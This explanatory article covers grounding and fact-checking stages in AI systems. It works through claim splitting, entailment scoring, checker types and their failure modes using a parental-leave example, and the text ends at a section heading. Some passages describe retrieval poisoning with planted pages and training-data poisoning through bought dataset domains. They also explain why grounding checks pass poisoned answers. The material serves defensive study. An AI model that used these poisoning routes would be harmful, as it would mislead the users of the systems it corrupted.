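# Grounding and Fact-Checking Stages in Compound AI Systems: What They Do against Hallucination and Data Poisoning

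## What is a grounding or fact-checking stage, and what is it meant to stop?

A grounding or fact-checking stage is the part of an AI product that checks a language model's answer before anyone reads or acts on it, then passes, changes or blocks the answer. It is one component of a compound AI system, a product built from linked parts such as language models, a search component, databases and filters. Examples of such systems include a company chatbot that answers from the staff handbook and a search engine that puts a written summary above its links. These checks are in commercial use. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* documents one that developers can call from their own products. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* explains to website owners how Google checks the responses in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results.

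Designers add a grounding or fact-checking stage because language models invent things and because people plant false text for them to repeat. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024) write in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on compound AI systems, that a "grounding block" fact-checks the generated content, which prevents hallucination (roughly, invented content) and weakens "isolated data poisoning", presumably corrupted training data that an attacker does not combine with another attack. They make this claim in two sentences before describing a hardware attack, and they support it with no experiment. The claim is plausible for some kinds of false answer and wrong for others, depending on what the checker can compare the answer with.

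### One question through the pipeline

Suppose a company gives new parents 16 weeks of leave, and its handbook says so. An employee asks the staff assistant how long parental leave is. In a pipeline like the one Banerjee and colleagues describe, the question goes through these steps:

1. Query preparation: a first component refines the question, perhaps by adding the employee's country.
2. Retrieval: a search component looks through the company's documents and fetches the pages that best match.
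3. Generation: a language model, the generator, receives the question together with those pages and drafts an answer.
4. Checking: a checker (a model, a rule or a database lookup) compares the claims in the draft with the evidence and gives a verdict. Checks for compliance and safety run at the same point.
5. Delivery: the employee sees whatever the checking stage let through.

Retrieval and generation together make up retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. RAG is attractive because the system's knowledge can change without retraining, according to a glossary of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025). If the leave policy changes, for example, somebody only has to edit one page. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of newer designs, describe the classic form as strictly one-way: the system fetches a fixed set of passages once and then writes,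 and it cannot search again if those passages are poor. "Agentic" systems instead use a loop in which the model decides when to search again, what query to use, and when to stop, so there are more places to add a check. For a question about leave, one check between draft and delivery is enough to show the problem.

*Cascade* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) uses "grounding" more broadly, to include human administrators or language models verifying each entry in the knowledge database. The grounding modules it describes also cross-reference external sources, resolve conflicts and block some outputs. Vetting a handbook page before the assistant is allowed to search it differs from comparing a finished answer with that page, and only the comparison, which assumes the page is correct, is a checking stage in the strict sense.

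### Three wrong answers

In case one, the search finds the true handbook page, which gives 16 weeks, but the generator writes "20 weeks" even though nobody has attacked the system. This is hallucination, and it comes in two forms. *HAD* (2025), a paper on models that detect hallucination, calls this one a "contradiction with input content" because the answer conflicts with the page. If the search had returned only the page on sick pay, the same answer would be "baseless information", because that page would neither support nor contradict it. *HAD* counts baseless information as an error only in tasks where the answer must keep to the supplied text, which is true of a staff assistant but not of a brainstorming tool.

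Papers define "hallucination" differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the prompt or the supplied context, and lists the lack of agreed definitions as an obstacle to benchmarking. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) uses the term for plausible but factually incorrect statements, without reference to a source. A broad definition is useful for a checking stage because it covers generated content that is false or that the evidence does not support, and does not require an attacker.

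In case two, an attacker has planted a page in the company's collection that says parental leave is 6 weeks. The search fetches the page and the generator repeats it accurately. This is called retrieval poisoning. The attacker doesn't need access to the model itself, but does need what NIST calls resource control, which is the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will take in when it answers.

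In case three, the model learned a false figure during training, say 12 weeks, and repeats it. If an attacker planted the figure, this is training-data poisoning, which NIST defines as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data. Developers scrape training text from so many places that attackers have a real opportunity to do this. In one route that NIST describes, a publisher distributes a dataset as a list of web addresses, and attackers buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. One firm's leave policy would be an unlikely target, but the mechanism would be the same for a drug dose. After training, the false figure is stored in the model's parameters, so there is no page to find and delete.

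Poisoning a model's training data and poisoning the documents it retrieves are very different attacks, despite the shared name. NIST's glossary reserves "poisoning attacks" for interference during training. NIST covers the poisoning of a RAG system's knowledge base in another chapter, under indirect prompt injection, which includes attacks that reach a model through material it reads. Banerjee and colleagues also define data poisoning as corrupted data in the training set, so their 2024 claim for the grounding block covers case three but not case two. Two years later, their paper *Cascade* lists planted documents among the things grounding prevents, but it counts vetting the database as part of grounding.

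### Grounded and factually correct

An answer is grounded if the evidence given to the system supports it, even if that evidence is false. It is factually correct if it is true, regardless of the evidence. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) turns this distinction into two rules for flagging an answer. The rules are for test questions with short reference answers, but the same logic applies to retrieved pages. Let R be the evidence and c a single claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that R gives sufficient evidence for c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that R contradicts c.

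- Faithfulness rule: flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- Factual-correctness rule: flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific factual claim that is untrue.

A reference can fail to support a claim (R ⊭ c) without contradicting it, as the page on sick pay shows. The faithfulness and factual-correctness rules agree about a bare correct answer, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They disagree when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference does not mention. For example, if the answer is "16 weeks, which you can split into two blocks" and the page does not mention that the leave can be split, though it can, the faithfulness rule flags the answer and the factual-correctness rule accepts it.

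Both rules depend on R. A benchmark's reference answers are supposed to be right, so treating a contradiction of them as an error is reasonable. But if the planted page replaces R, the true answer, "16 weeks", contradicts it, and even the factual-correctness rule flags that answer as an error.

Crossing the two properties gives four cells:

| | Factually correct | Factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "16 weeks", from the true handbook page | Case two: "6 weeks", from the planted page |
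| Not grounded | "16 weeks", when the search returned only the page on sick pay | Case one: "20 weeks", invented. Case three: "12 weeks", learned in training, with no retrieved page to support it |

A check against the retrieved documents can tell whether they support an answer (the rows) but not whether the answer is true (the columns). It can flag case one, and also case three if the retrieved pages are clean and the checker relies on them rather than on something it learned itself. It passes both case two and the right answer in the same row, and it flags the true answer from the model's memory along with the inventions. Valjakka and colleagues make half of this point about checkers that test for entailment, meaning whether a claim must be true if a given text is true. Such a checker judges claims only against that text, so it cannot separate unsupported claims that are true from those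 that are false. The other half follows from the same definition, since a page stating that leave is 6 weeks entails "leave is 6 weeks" even if the page is wrong.

Microsoft's service has an optional correction feature that rewrites an ungrounded answer to match the source. In Microsoft's examples, it changes "The patient name is Kevin" to give the name as Jane, because the source has Jane, and it changes the date of the Battle of Hastings in a summary from 1065 to 1066, because the source has 1066. The feature works the same way whether or not the source is right. If the summary had 1066 and the source had 1065, it would replace the correct year with the wrong one. Microsoft advises developers to make sure their grounding sources are accurate and up to date, which leaves developers responsible for the truth of the evidence.

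The distinction between correct and grounded answers matters in practice because many correct answers can be ungrounded. The AI start-up Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the New York Times in late 2025 and early 2026, using one model to judge whether each overview was correct and another to judge whether the cited pages supported each sentence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that, across 4,326 searches, the overviews were correct 91% of the time with the Gemini 3 model, but the linked sources failed to support 56% of those correct answers. About half of all the answers were therefore correct but ungrounded. The standard was strict, since an answer counted as ungrounded if the linked sites "did not completely support" it, in the wording of the Times report carried by the Miami Herald. Google said the study has "serious holes".

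In a small experiment, Chauhan (2026) tested whether grounded answers are more likely to be correct. The system in *PageRecall* answers questions about research papers and cites the pages it relied on, and a gate then checks each answer against the text of those pages. The auditing model was told to mark a claim as unsupported if the pages did not state it, even if it was true. Of 41 multiple-choice answers, 25 passed, and 22 of those were correct. Of the 16 that failed, 15 were correct. These counts are too small to show that ungrounded answers do better, and 26 free-form answers showed a weak effect in the other direction (8 of 14 supported answers were correct, against 5 of 12 unsupported). Chauhan had expected the gate's verdict to predict correctness, but on this data it hardly did. Blocking every answer that failed would have cut multiple-choice accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%. One likely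 reason so many unsupported answers were correct is that the model had seen some of these papers in training and could answer without reading the right page.

An accuracy score alone does not show these differences. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for geographic questions, argues that earlier tests cannot distinguish a model that used the text it was given from one that ignored the text and happened to be right. It therefore labels each claim twice, once for where it came from and once for whether it is correct. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), a study of memory in AI agents, points out that a grounded answer can still leave out items the question asked for. Even if "16 weeks" is grounded and true, it would be a poor reply to an employee who had also asked whether the leave is paid.

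### Measuring a checker

Research on checking stages repeatedly uses five measures. Suppose the staff assistant gives 200 answers, 20 of them bad, and the checker flags 25 answers, 15 of them bad.

- Recall is the share of bad items that the checker flags: 15 of 20, or 75%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact bad: 15 of 25, or 60%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of good items that the checker flags: 10 of 180, or 5.6%.
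- AUROC, for checkers that give a score instead of a yes or no, is the chance that a random bad item scores as more suspect than a random good one. There are 3,600 ways to pair a bad answer with a good one here, and if the bad one has the higher score in 3,240 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5.
- The attack success rate, as *PoisonedRAG* (2024) defines it in a study of planted documents, is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's chosen false answer. If an attacker plants pages for 10 questions and gets the intended answer on 7, it is 70%.

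The first four metrics describe the checker, while attack success rate describes the whole pipeline. It can therefore fall because the search component missed the planted page, even if the checker contributed nothing to the drop.

Precision also depends on how common bad answers are. If the 20 bad answers were among 2,000 answers instead of 200, a checker with the same recall and false-alarm rate would still catch 15 of them, but it would raise 110 false alarms, and its precision would drop from 60% to 12%.

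All of these figures except attack success rate depend on what "bad" means. If Chauhan's gate is treated as a detector of wrong answers, which was not its purpose, its recall on the multiple-choice questions is 1 in 4, its precision 1 in 16 and its false-alarm rate 41%. The same verdicts could be flawless as judgements of whether the cited pages support the answers. Valjakka and colleagues found this mismatch between correctness and support in benchmarks. They had people label 900 answers for factual correctness and compared those labels with the automatic ones that researchers commonly use. Where the automatic labels came close to the strict faithfulness rule, the errors were mostly flags on answers that the human annotator had accepted. For most pairings of judge model and generator, agreement with the human labels improved when the judge was instructed to assess factual correctness instead.

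## How does the stage check an answer, step by step?

Most checking stages split an answer into claims, compare each claim with evidence, and combine the verdicts into a decision about the whole answer. Suppose an employee asks the staff assistant how long parental leave is and whether it is paid, and the generator drafts: "Parental leave is 16 weeks. It is on full pay, and you can split it into two blocks." The handbook gives 16 weeks at 80% of salary and does not mention splitting the leave, although the company allows it. A good check should accept the length, catch the error about pay, and sensibly handle the claim about two blocks, which the handbook doesn't support.

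### Splitting the answer

The coarsest approach treats each sentence as one claim. The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* works this way and accepts a claim only if the reference texts support all of it. If those texts name Kate Winslet as a star of *Titanic*, the sentence "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" gets no citation, even though half of it is right. The second sentence of the leave answer would also fail, and the verdict would not show whether the pay or the two blocks was the cause.

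Finer-grained systems ask a language model to break each sentence into single propositions. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a detector whose splitting model receives only the answer, so the evidence cannot influence how the model words the claims. The model must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may". In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) tell their model to copy claims word for word, because a paraphrase could correct an error before the checker sees it.

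Splitting an answer into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, note that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides into two claims, but that one could keep dividing until reaching claims like "California exists". Stopping too early is also a mistake. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that a model tended to accept a compound claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

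A claim that the splitter drops reaches the reader unchecked. Metropolitansky and Larson measured this on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Their method, Claimify, captured 88% of the checkable pieces of information, while an earlier method, VeriScore, captured 56%. Another method, DnD, captured 92%, but 11% of the claims it produced did not follow from the original text, so the checker would be judging statements the answer never made.

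Splitting a claim into pieces does not clearly improve the final verdict. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on complex rumours from Twitter and measured F1, which balances precision and recall. Judging each rumour whole gave an F1 of 0.56. Splitting raised this to 0.63 when people supplied both the matching evidence and the correct verdict for every piece. With the matching evidence but no verdicts, it was 0.55. On another dataset, where the model received the pieces and all the evidence for the whole claim, splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69.

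Yu and colleagues had better results with AI-written answers. Their full pipeline reached an F1 of 0.78 at deciding whether an answer contained a hallucination, against 0.73 for a single prompt without splitting. The difference was much larger for locating the hallucinated text, 0.40 against 0.08. So splitting may help mainly by showing where the error is, which matters a great deal if the next step is to repair it.

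### Making each claim stand alone

The second sentence of the leave answer begins with "It". A careless split produces the claim "The leave is on full pay", and a search for that could return the handbook's page on sick leave, which is on full pay for the first ten weeks. The checker would then use that page to accept a false claim about parental leave. To prevent this, designers have a model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, in this case as "Parental leave is on full pay".

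In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a small language model restores the context that claims lose in splitting. It replaces pronouns, completes partial names, puts back missing relations of time, cause and comparison, and adds whatever the original sentence presupposed. Finally, it revises each claim so that somebody could verify it objectively.

Because it is hard to judge by eye whether a claim has enough context, Metropolitansky and Larson tested whether adding the missing context would change the outcome. For each claim, they generated a second version with as much context as possible, searched for evidence for both, and compared the results. Even for Claimify, which did best, the verdict changed for about 12% of claims. For another 7 or 8%, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the full one. In one of their examples,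 a sentence calls a man named Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If this is shortened to a claim that people have described Miller as an architect, a page about a Miller who designs buildings could support it.

Claim extraction can look more reliable when people check the claims by hand. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the original answer and 13 that did not stand alone. But they were checking whether a reader could interpret each claim, and a readable claim can still lead a search to the wrong page.

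Adding context can also introduce errors, since the rewriting model may guess. Claimify puts inferred words in square brackets to mark them as less reliable. If a sentence has two plausible readings and the surrounding text does not show which is right, Claimify drops the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) avoids rewriting. Its method finds evidence for the separate parts of a claim, then scores that evidence against the full original claim.

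### Setting aside what cannot be checked

Some sentences make no factual claim. Google Cloud's service, for example, marks "Here is what I found" as needing no grounding check. The stage can also skip opinions, advice and hypothetical examples. If it checks them, they count as unsupported, which can unfairly penalise the generator, as *DecMetrics* (2025) notes.

Extraction methods differ widely in which sentences they treat as factual. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, SAFE extracted claims from over 90% of the sentences that people had marked as containing nothing factual. VeriScore almost never did so, but it skipped about a third of the sentences that did contain a factual claim. Skipping is the worse error for a safety check, because extracting an unnecessary claim adds a search and perhaps a false alarm, while a skipped claim is never checked.

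A claim can also be factual but outside what the evidence covers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) checks medical answers against guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology. Its splitter tags each claim as a fact about the guideline or a fact about the patient, because no guideline can confirm that a particular patient is 70 years old. The tag keeps true details about the patient from being flagged as unsupported, but it also lets invented ones through.

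### Finding the evidence

The easiest evidence to obtain is the set of pages the generator has already received. Yu and colleagues use only these pages because an auditor can then verify every verdict by reading the same documents. However, the check can't use anything the original search missed. If the search missed the page on pay, nothing in the evidence contradicts "full pay", and the verdict on that claim changes from contradicted to undecided. A fresh search for each claim, as in the cardiology pipeline, can find pages that a search on the whole question missed, but it takes more work and can fail in other ways.

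A checker that receives a long document all at once may overlook a single contradicting line. To avoid this, Oukelmoun and colleagues cut each document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives at most 31 passages of very different sizes, and test each claim against all of them. But small passages can separate facts that a claim depends on. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the answer claims that verified new users can get one seven-day extension of a free trial. One sentence in the source limits the extension to the free trial, another requires users to be new and verified, and a third gives the seven days. No small passage contains all three, so the claim looks unsupported in each of them until a second pass covers the whole text.

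### Scoring claims and combining the verdicts

For each pair of claim and passage, a typical checker returns three probabilities: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. A claim's support score is its highest entailment probability over all the passages. If E is the set of passages and c the claim, then

s(c) = max over e in E of P(e entails c),

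and the threshold rule counts c as supported if s(c) ≥ θ, for some cut-off θ. Groundedness for the whole answer is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims.

The table works this through for the leave answer, with invented probabilities and three handbook pages as evidence.

| Claim | Page on length of leave | Page on parental pay | Page on sick leave | Support score s(c) | Highest contradiction |
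|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parental leave is 16 weeks | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| Parental leave is on full pay | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Employees can split parental leave into two blocks | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

With θ = 0.6, only the claim about the length of leave counts as supported, so groundedness is 1/3, or 33%. With θ = 0.1, all three claims count as supported and groundedness is 100%, even though the page on pay contradicts one of them. The result depends heavily on the cut-off, which the formula does not set. *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that a support score has a clear meaning as a measure of risk only after it has been calibrated against actual correctness.

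Taking a maximum also means that extra passages can raise the support score but never lower it, so adding passages does not necessarily make the check stricter. If each irrelevant passage had a 5% chance of wrongly scoring above the cut-off, independently of the others, a false claim would get through 23% of the time with 5 passages and 80% of the time with 31. Real passages overlap, so the true figures would differ.

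Measuring contradiction as well as support helps with this. Oukelmoun and colleagues subtract the highest contradiction probability from the highest entailment probability, which gives 0.94 for the length of leave, −0.83 for full pay and 0.07 for the two blocks. A score near zero means either that the evidence hardly bears on the claim or that some of it strongly supports the claim and some strongly contradicts it. If the search also returned an old handbook page that gives 12 weeks, the true claim about 16 weeks might score 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01. Using the support score alone, the stage would have accepted the claim without showing the conflict.

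The stage then judges the whole answer, and systems differ in how much one bad claim counts. Google Cloud's service reports an overall support score that roughly follows the share of grounded claims, so a two-sentence answer whose second sentence wrongly says Brad Pitt was in *Titanic* scores 0.54. Yu and colleagues flag the whole answer if the evidence contradicts or fails to support any claim. Oukelmoun and colleagues flag it if any claim scores zero or less, and otherwise take the geometric mean of the claim scores, which one weak claim lowers sharply. Without the claim about pay, the leave answer would have scores of 0.94 and 0.07. Their geometric mean is 0.26, which gives a hallucination score of 1 − 0.26 = 0.74, above the cut-off of 0.5. With an ordinary average, the hallucination score would have been 0.495 and the answer would have passed.

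A strict rule, which rejects an answer if any claim fails, is more likely to wrongly reject longer answers. If the checker wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, and its errors are independent, an answer with ten good claims has about a 40% chance of being rejected. Averaging the claim scores can instead hide a serious error, since an answer with nine harmless true statements and one wrong drug dose still scores 90%.

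The score also depends on which claims the denominator includes. Suppose the assistant cites a source for the claims about length and pay but not for the claim about two blocks. Dividing by only the claims that have evidence gives 1/2, so omitting a citation raises the score. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) therefore divides by all the claims under evaluation, which gives 1/3, and separately reports how many claims an evaluator could assess.

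### Acting on the verdict

After the verdicts, a system can pass the answer, add citations, rewrite it, abstain or block it. Blocking is easy to build but wasteful, since it would also withhold the correct "16 weeks" from the employee.

Citations leave the reader to decide whether to trust each claim. Google Cloud's service links each supported claim to the passages that support it. The default confidence cut-off is 0.6, and a higher cut-off gives fewer but stronger citations. The service takes less than half a second, so a chatbot can call it for every reply. However, the reader has to notice when a sentence has no citation and treat that as a warning.

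Rewriting keeps more of the answer. Microsoft's correction feature sends an ungrounded sentence to a language model, which compares it with the source documents. The model rewrites the sentence if some of its content comes from those documents, and the system may delete it if none does. For the leave answer, a claim-by-claim correction would change full pay to 80% of salary and probably delete the claim about two blocks, even though it is true. The correction is also generated text and can contain new errors, so it needs another check.

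Abstaining means declining to give a verdict or an answer. In *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, the system gives a grounded answer only if its best-supported candidate reaches the threshold. Otherwise, it either declines or gives the answer with a note that the evidence does not verify it. For the two blocks, such a note would be the most honest outcome.

Akhter and colleagues argue that an undecided verdict on one part of a claim does less damage later than a wrong one. They compared two models for judging the parts, one of which answered "unverified" 35% of the time and the other 16%. The more cautious model was clearly worse at judging parts (F1 of 0.46 against 0.57), but with matching evidence for each part, the final verdicts were almost as good (0.58 against 0.60). This gives their argument some support, though the cautious model's results varied widely between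 runs, and it recognised only 4% of the false parts, against 31% for the other model.

### Correcting only what the guideline refutes

The cardiology pipeline of Masimov and colleagues shows how these choices fit together. Its knowledge base holds 627 records from four guidelines, which the researchers checked by hand against the originals, and it answers questions in five stages:

1. Generation: GPT-5.4 answers from memory, in six or seven sentences, without any guideline text. The prompt tells it not to hedge, because vague wording can carry an error past the check.
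2. Decomposition: a smaller and cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, splits the answer and tags each claim as guideline fact or patient detail.
3. Retrieval: for each guideline fact, a search returns the five closest passages. The researchers tried large and small passages, and also tried restricting the search to the right guideline and section.
4. Verification: GPT-4.1-mini labels each claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, names the passage it relied on and gives a one-line reason.
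5. Correction: GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims. The pipeline then splits and checks the new answer again, for up to three rounds, and stops early once no claim is refuted.

Generating without retrieval is unusual for a product. The researchers did it so that errors would arise naturally and they could study how well the later stages handled them.

The pipeline acts only on refuted claims, so unverifiable claims pass through just as supported ones do. In the leave answer, it would correct the pay and keep the two blocks, which is the right result here. But it would also keep an invented perk that no page mentions. The search is therefore very important, because if it misses the passage that refutes a claim, the pipeline can treat the claim as unverifiable and leave the error in place.

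Repeated correction can also introduce errors. If the checker wrongly refutes a true claim, the rewriting model has to revise it anyway, and may replace it with a false claim or weaken it until the checker accepts it. The loop ends when the checker refutes nothing more, even if the answer is still wrong. In the researchers' audit, correction itself caused 35% of the genuine errors left in final answers.

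### Splitting the evidence instead

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, turn the procedure around and split the retrieved text rather than the answer. From a question q and the retrieved text, a language model first extracts a list F of short facts that bear on the question, ideally with conditions and exceptions as separate items. It then drafts an answer a and a short rationale r from that list. A separate prompt scores how well the facts support the draft:

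s = S(q, F, a, r), between 0 and 1.

If the score s is at least the fixed threshold τ, the draft becomes the final answer. Otherwise, the model revises it. This takes three model calls, or four with a revision. The system records the facts, the draft, the score and the final answer so that readers can see where an error came in.

For the leave question, the list would contain "Parental leave is 16 weeks" and "Pay during parental leave is 80% of salary". A draft promising full pay should get a low score and trigger a revision. However, the whole draft gets only one score, which does not show which statement is at fault.

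Huang and colleagues tested PAVE with GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and kept the retrieval fixed. Accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.3% on yes/no/maybe medical questions, and from 62.4% to 95.1% on SQuAD, where answers are short phrases from a given text. Scoring drafts against the raw text, without the list of facts, reached only 63.6% on SQuAD, so the list seems to matter a great deal. But part of that gain may come from shorter answers, which are probably easier to mark as correct. On a sample of 100 questions, the median answer was 71 words long with scoring alone and 2 words long with PAVE, the same as the reference answers.

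The design has two weak points. The scoring prompt uses the list of facts, not the original text, so if the extraction step drops an exception, the score cannot reflect it. PAVE also does not rescore an answer after revising it, so the drafts that most needed checking are returned with unchecked revisions.

### What a conformal guarantee promises

In all these designs somebody has to pick a cut-off. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calculate theirs from labelled examples and get a guarantee in return. For each claim, their method returns one set of passages that seem to support it and another set that seem to refute it. The guarantee for the support set is

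P(the set contains at least one truly supporting passage) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is an error rate that the designer chooses. The refutation set has a matching guarantee. If a claim has real evidence on both sides, both sets succeed with probability at least 1 − 2α.

The cut-off is calculated from n claims with known supporting passages. Each claim's score is 1 minus the highest entailment probability among its supporting passages, so a low score means that the checker gave at least one of them a high probability. When the n scores are sorted from lowest to highest, the cut-off is the score at position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new claim, the support set contains every retrieved passage for which 1 minus the entailment probability is no higher than the cut-off.

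With 19 claims and α = 0.1, k is 18. If the new claim comes from the same source as the 19, its number is equally likely to take any of 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it is no higher than the 18th number is at least 18 in 20, or 90%. If the 18th number is 0.85, the set includes every passage with an entailment probability of at least 0.15.

This reasoning holds for any checker, because a poor one ends up with a looser cut-off and returns more passages. When Jenkins and Cardei swapped in a weaker model, the support sets still contained real support for 88% of claims, close to the 90% target, but their average size grew from 3.3 passages to 6.7. The guarantee is most useful to a human reviewer who wants at least one good passage and can discard the rest.

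It does not cover the verdict. If only one set has passages, the method gives that side's verdict, and if both are empty, it abstains. If both have passages, it picks the side with the higher top probability. The 16-week claim, with 0.96 for and 0.95 against, would count as supported, by a margin of 0.01, though the reviewer would still see the old page. On FEVER, a standard fact-checking dataset, the verdicts were right for 80% of claims, about the same as trusting only the highest-scoring passage.

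The guarantee also rests on two assumptions. One is exchangeability, roughly meaning that the labelled claims and the new ones are random draws from the same source. Even within FEVER, the support sets succeeded for only 83% of claims against a target of 90%. Shuffling the claims before dividing them into calibration and test sets raised this to about 89%, which suggests that the original order had put different kinds of claim in each set.

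The other assumption is that the search has found a passage that supports the claim. Jenkins and Cardei ran a small live test in which a system searched, answered 60 questions and split its answers into 194 claims. The search found no support for 176 of them, largely because the generator had filled its answers with remarks about missing context. For 17 of the 18 claims that had support, the method included the supporting passage. But it also labelled over half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence either way. A loose cut-off probably explains this, since some irrelevant passage will nearly always pass it.

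### History: the early methods

The procedure took shape between 2022 and 2024, and its first versions have since been replaced. RARR (2022) searched for evidence about a finished text and edited the text to agree with it. Pipelines like the cardiology one now do this claim by claim and keep a reason for each edit. FActScore (2023) split text such as biographies into atomic facts and reported the share supported by a source such as Wikipedia. SAFE (2024) built on FActScore's splitting prompt, added a separate step to restore context and checked claims with web searches. Claimify has since improved on SAFE's extraction. In Chain-of-Verification (2023), a model wrote questions about its own draft, answered them separately and revised the draft; PAVE instead checks a draft against retrieved text. Lam and Semnani's *Minimizing Hallucination in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes WikiChat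 (2023), which combined two routes in seven stages. In one, it searched Wikipedia and summarised what it found. In the other, it let a model answer freely, split that answer into claims and removed those that failed a check. It then drafted a reply from both results and refined it. With n retrieved documents and c claims, this took 5 + n + c model calls. WikiChat's developers later replaced its English-only search component with a multilingual one, and newer agentic systems use a search loop instead of the fixed sequence.

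## What kinds of checker are there, and what can each one see?

In most of the pipelines above, the checker takes a claim and a passage and returns a verdict. Checkers range from small classifiers to logic solvers, and each kind misses some errors because of what it takes as input. Most of the comparisons below use RAGTruth, a collection of nearly 18,000 answers from six language models in which people marked the unsupported parts. It covers question answering, summaries and descriptions written from structured data.

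### Trained classifiers

An entailment classifier, which developers train on labelled pairs of passage and claim, can produce the entailment probabilities described earlier. Researchers often use two such classifiers, MiniCheck and AlignScore, for comparison, and Vectara offers a commercial model that gives one consistency score for a whole answer. A span classifier checks smaller parts of the answer. LettuceDetect, for example, receives the retrieved text, the question and the answer, and labels each token (a word or part of a word) in the answer as supported or not. In the leave answer, it could highlight "full pay" but would not return the handbook line that contradicts it.

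These models are small, so they take little compute. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured 53 milliseconds per answer for the smaller version of LettuceDetect and 81 for the larger, on a data-centre graphics chip.

LettuceDetect and Vectara's model tend to flag few answers and to be right about the ones they flag. Yu and colleagues tested both on 2,675 RAGTruth answers with corrected labels. LettuceDetect had 91% precision and 55% recall, and Vectara's model had 89% and 61%. On a set of 408 summaries and answers to questions, recall fell to 23% for LettuceDetect and 27% for Vectara's model. LettuceDetect probably misses some errors because it was trained on the original labels, which left many errors unmarked.

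The classifier's performance seems to depend heavily on how much text it judges at once. Rathmayr and colleagues gave MiniCheck whole answers and got an AUROC of 0.66. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) reports 0.83 when MiniCheck judged one sentence at a time. The first test ranked answers and the second ranked sentences, on different samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, giving such a classifier whole answers probably wastes much of its ability.

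A span classifier uses only the text. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that it relies on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never said.

### Language models as judges

In Yu and colleagues' pipeline and the cardiology pipeline, a general-purpose language model judges the claims instead. The system can use either the model's written verdict or the probability it assigns to "yes". This approach needs no labelled training data, and the model can give reasons for its verdict.

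In Bouke's comparison, the most accurate checker was the judge, a model with 14 billion parameters that assessed one sentence at a time. It reached an AUROC of 0.85 on RAGTruth. It also used the most computation, about 28 times as much per sentence as MiniCheck.

The results depend heavily on the judging model. When Yu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GLM-4.7, a more expensive model, recall on their larger set rose from 92% to 99%, but precision fell from 78% to 66%. The wording of the prompt matters too. Rathmayr and colleagues asked four models whether any part of a whole answer lacked support, and got AUROCs from 0.42, worse than guessing, to 0.73. The smallest model almost never answered yes. The 0.73 came from a model the same size as Bouke's judge, so asking about a whole answer may again explain much of the difference from Bouke's result.

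A judge also has knowledge from its own training, so it can accept a true claim that the page does not contain, or a false claim that it and the generator both learned from the same sources.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Another approach is to run the same question through the generator several times and measure how much the answers differ. Guessed answers tend to vary between runs, so if one run gives 20 weeks of leave and others give 12, 18 and 26, the figure is suspect. SelfCheckGPT uses a language model to compare the answer with each of the other samples. A related measure, semantic entropy, is based on differences in meaning, so "16 weeks" and "sixteen weeks" count as the same answer. Rathmayr and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as generating the answer once, which means a delay of seconds.

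Agreement between samples shows that the generator is consistent, not that it is right. As Bouke notes, the method misses an unsupported claim that the model repeats consistently. This is a serious weakness against poisoning, because if a planted page gives 6 weeks, every sample will probably repeat that figure. Likewise, if the model firmly learned 12 weeks in training, every sample will give 12.

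Yu and colleagues adapted SelfCheckGPT to retrieved text, with ten samples per question. On their larger set, every answer it flagged was bad, but it caught only 17% of the bad answers. It missed so many partly because it flagged an answer only if about half of the samples failed to support it.

### Probes on a second model

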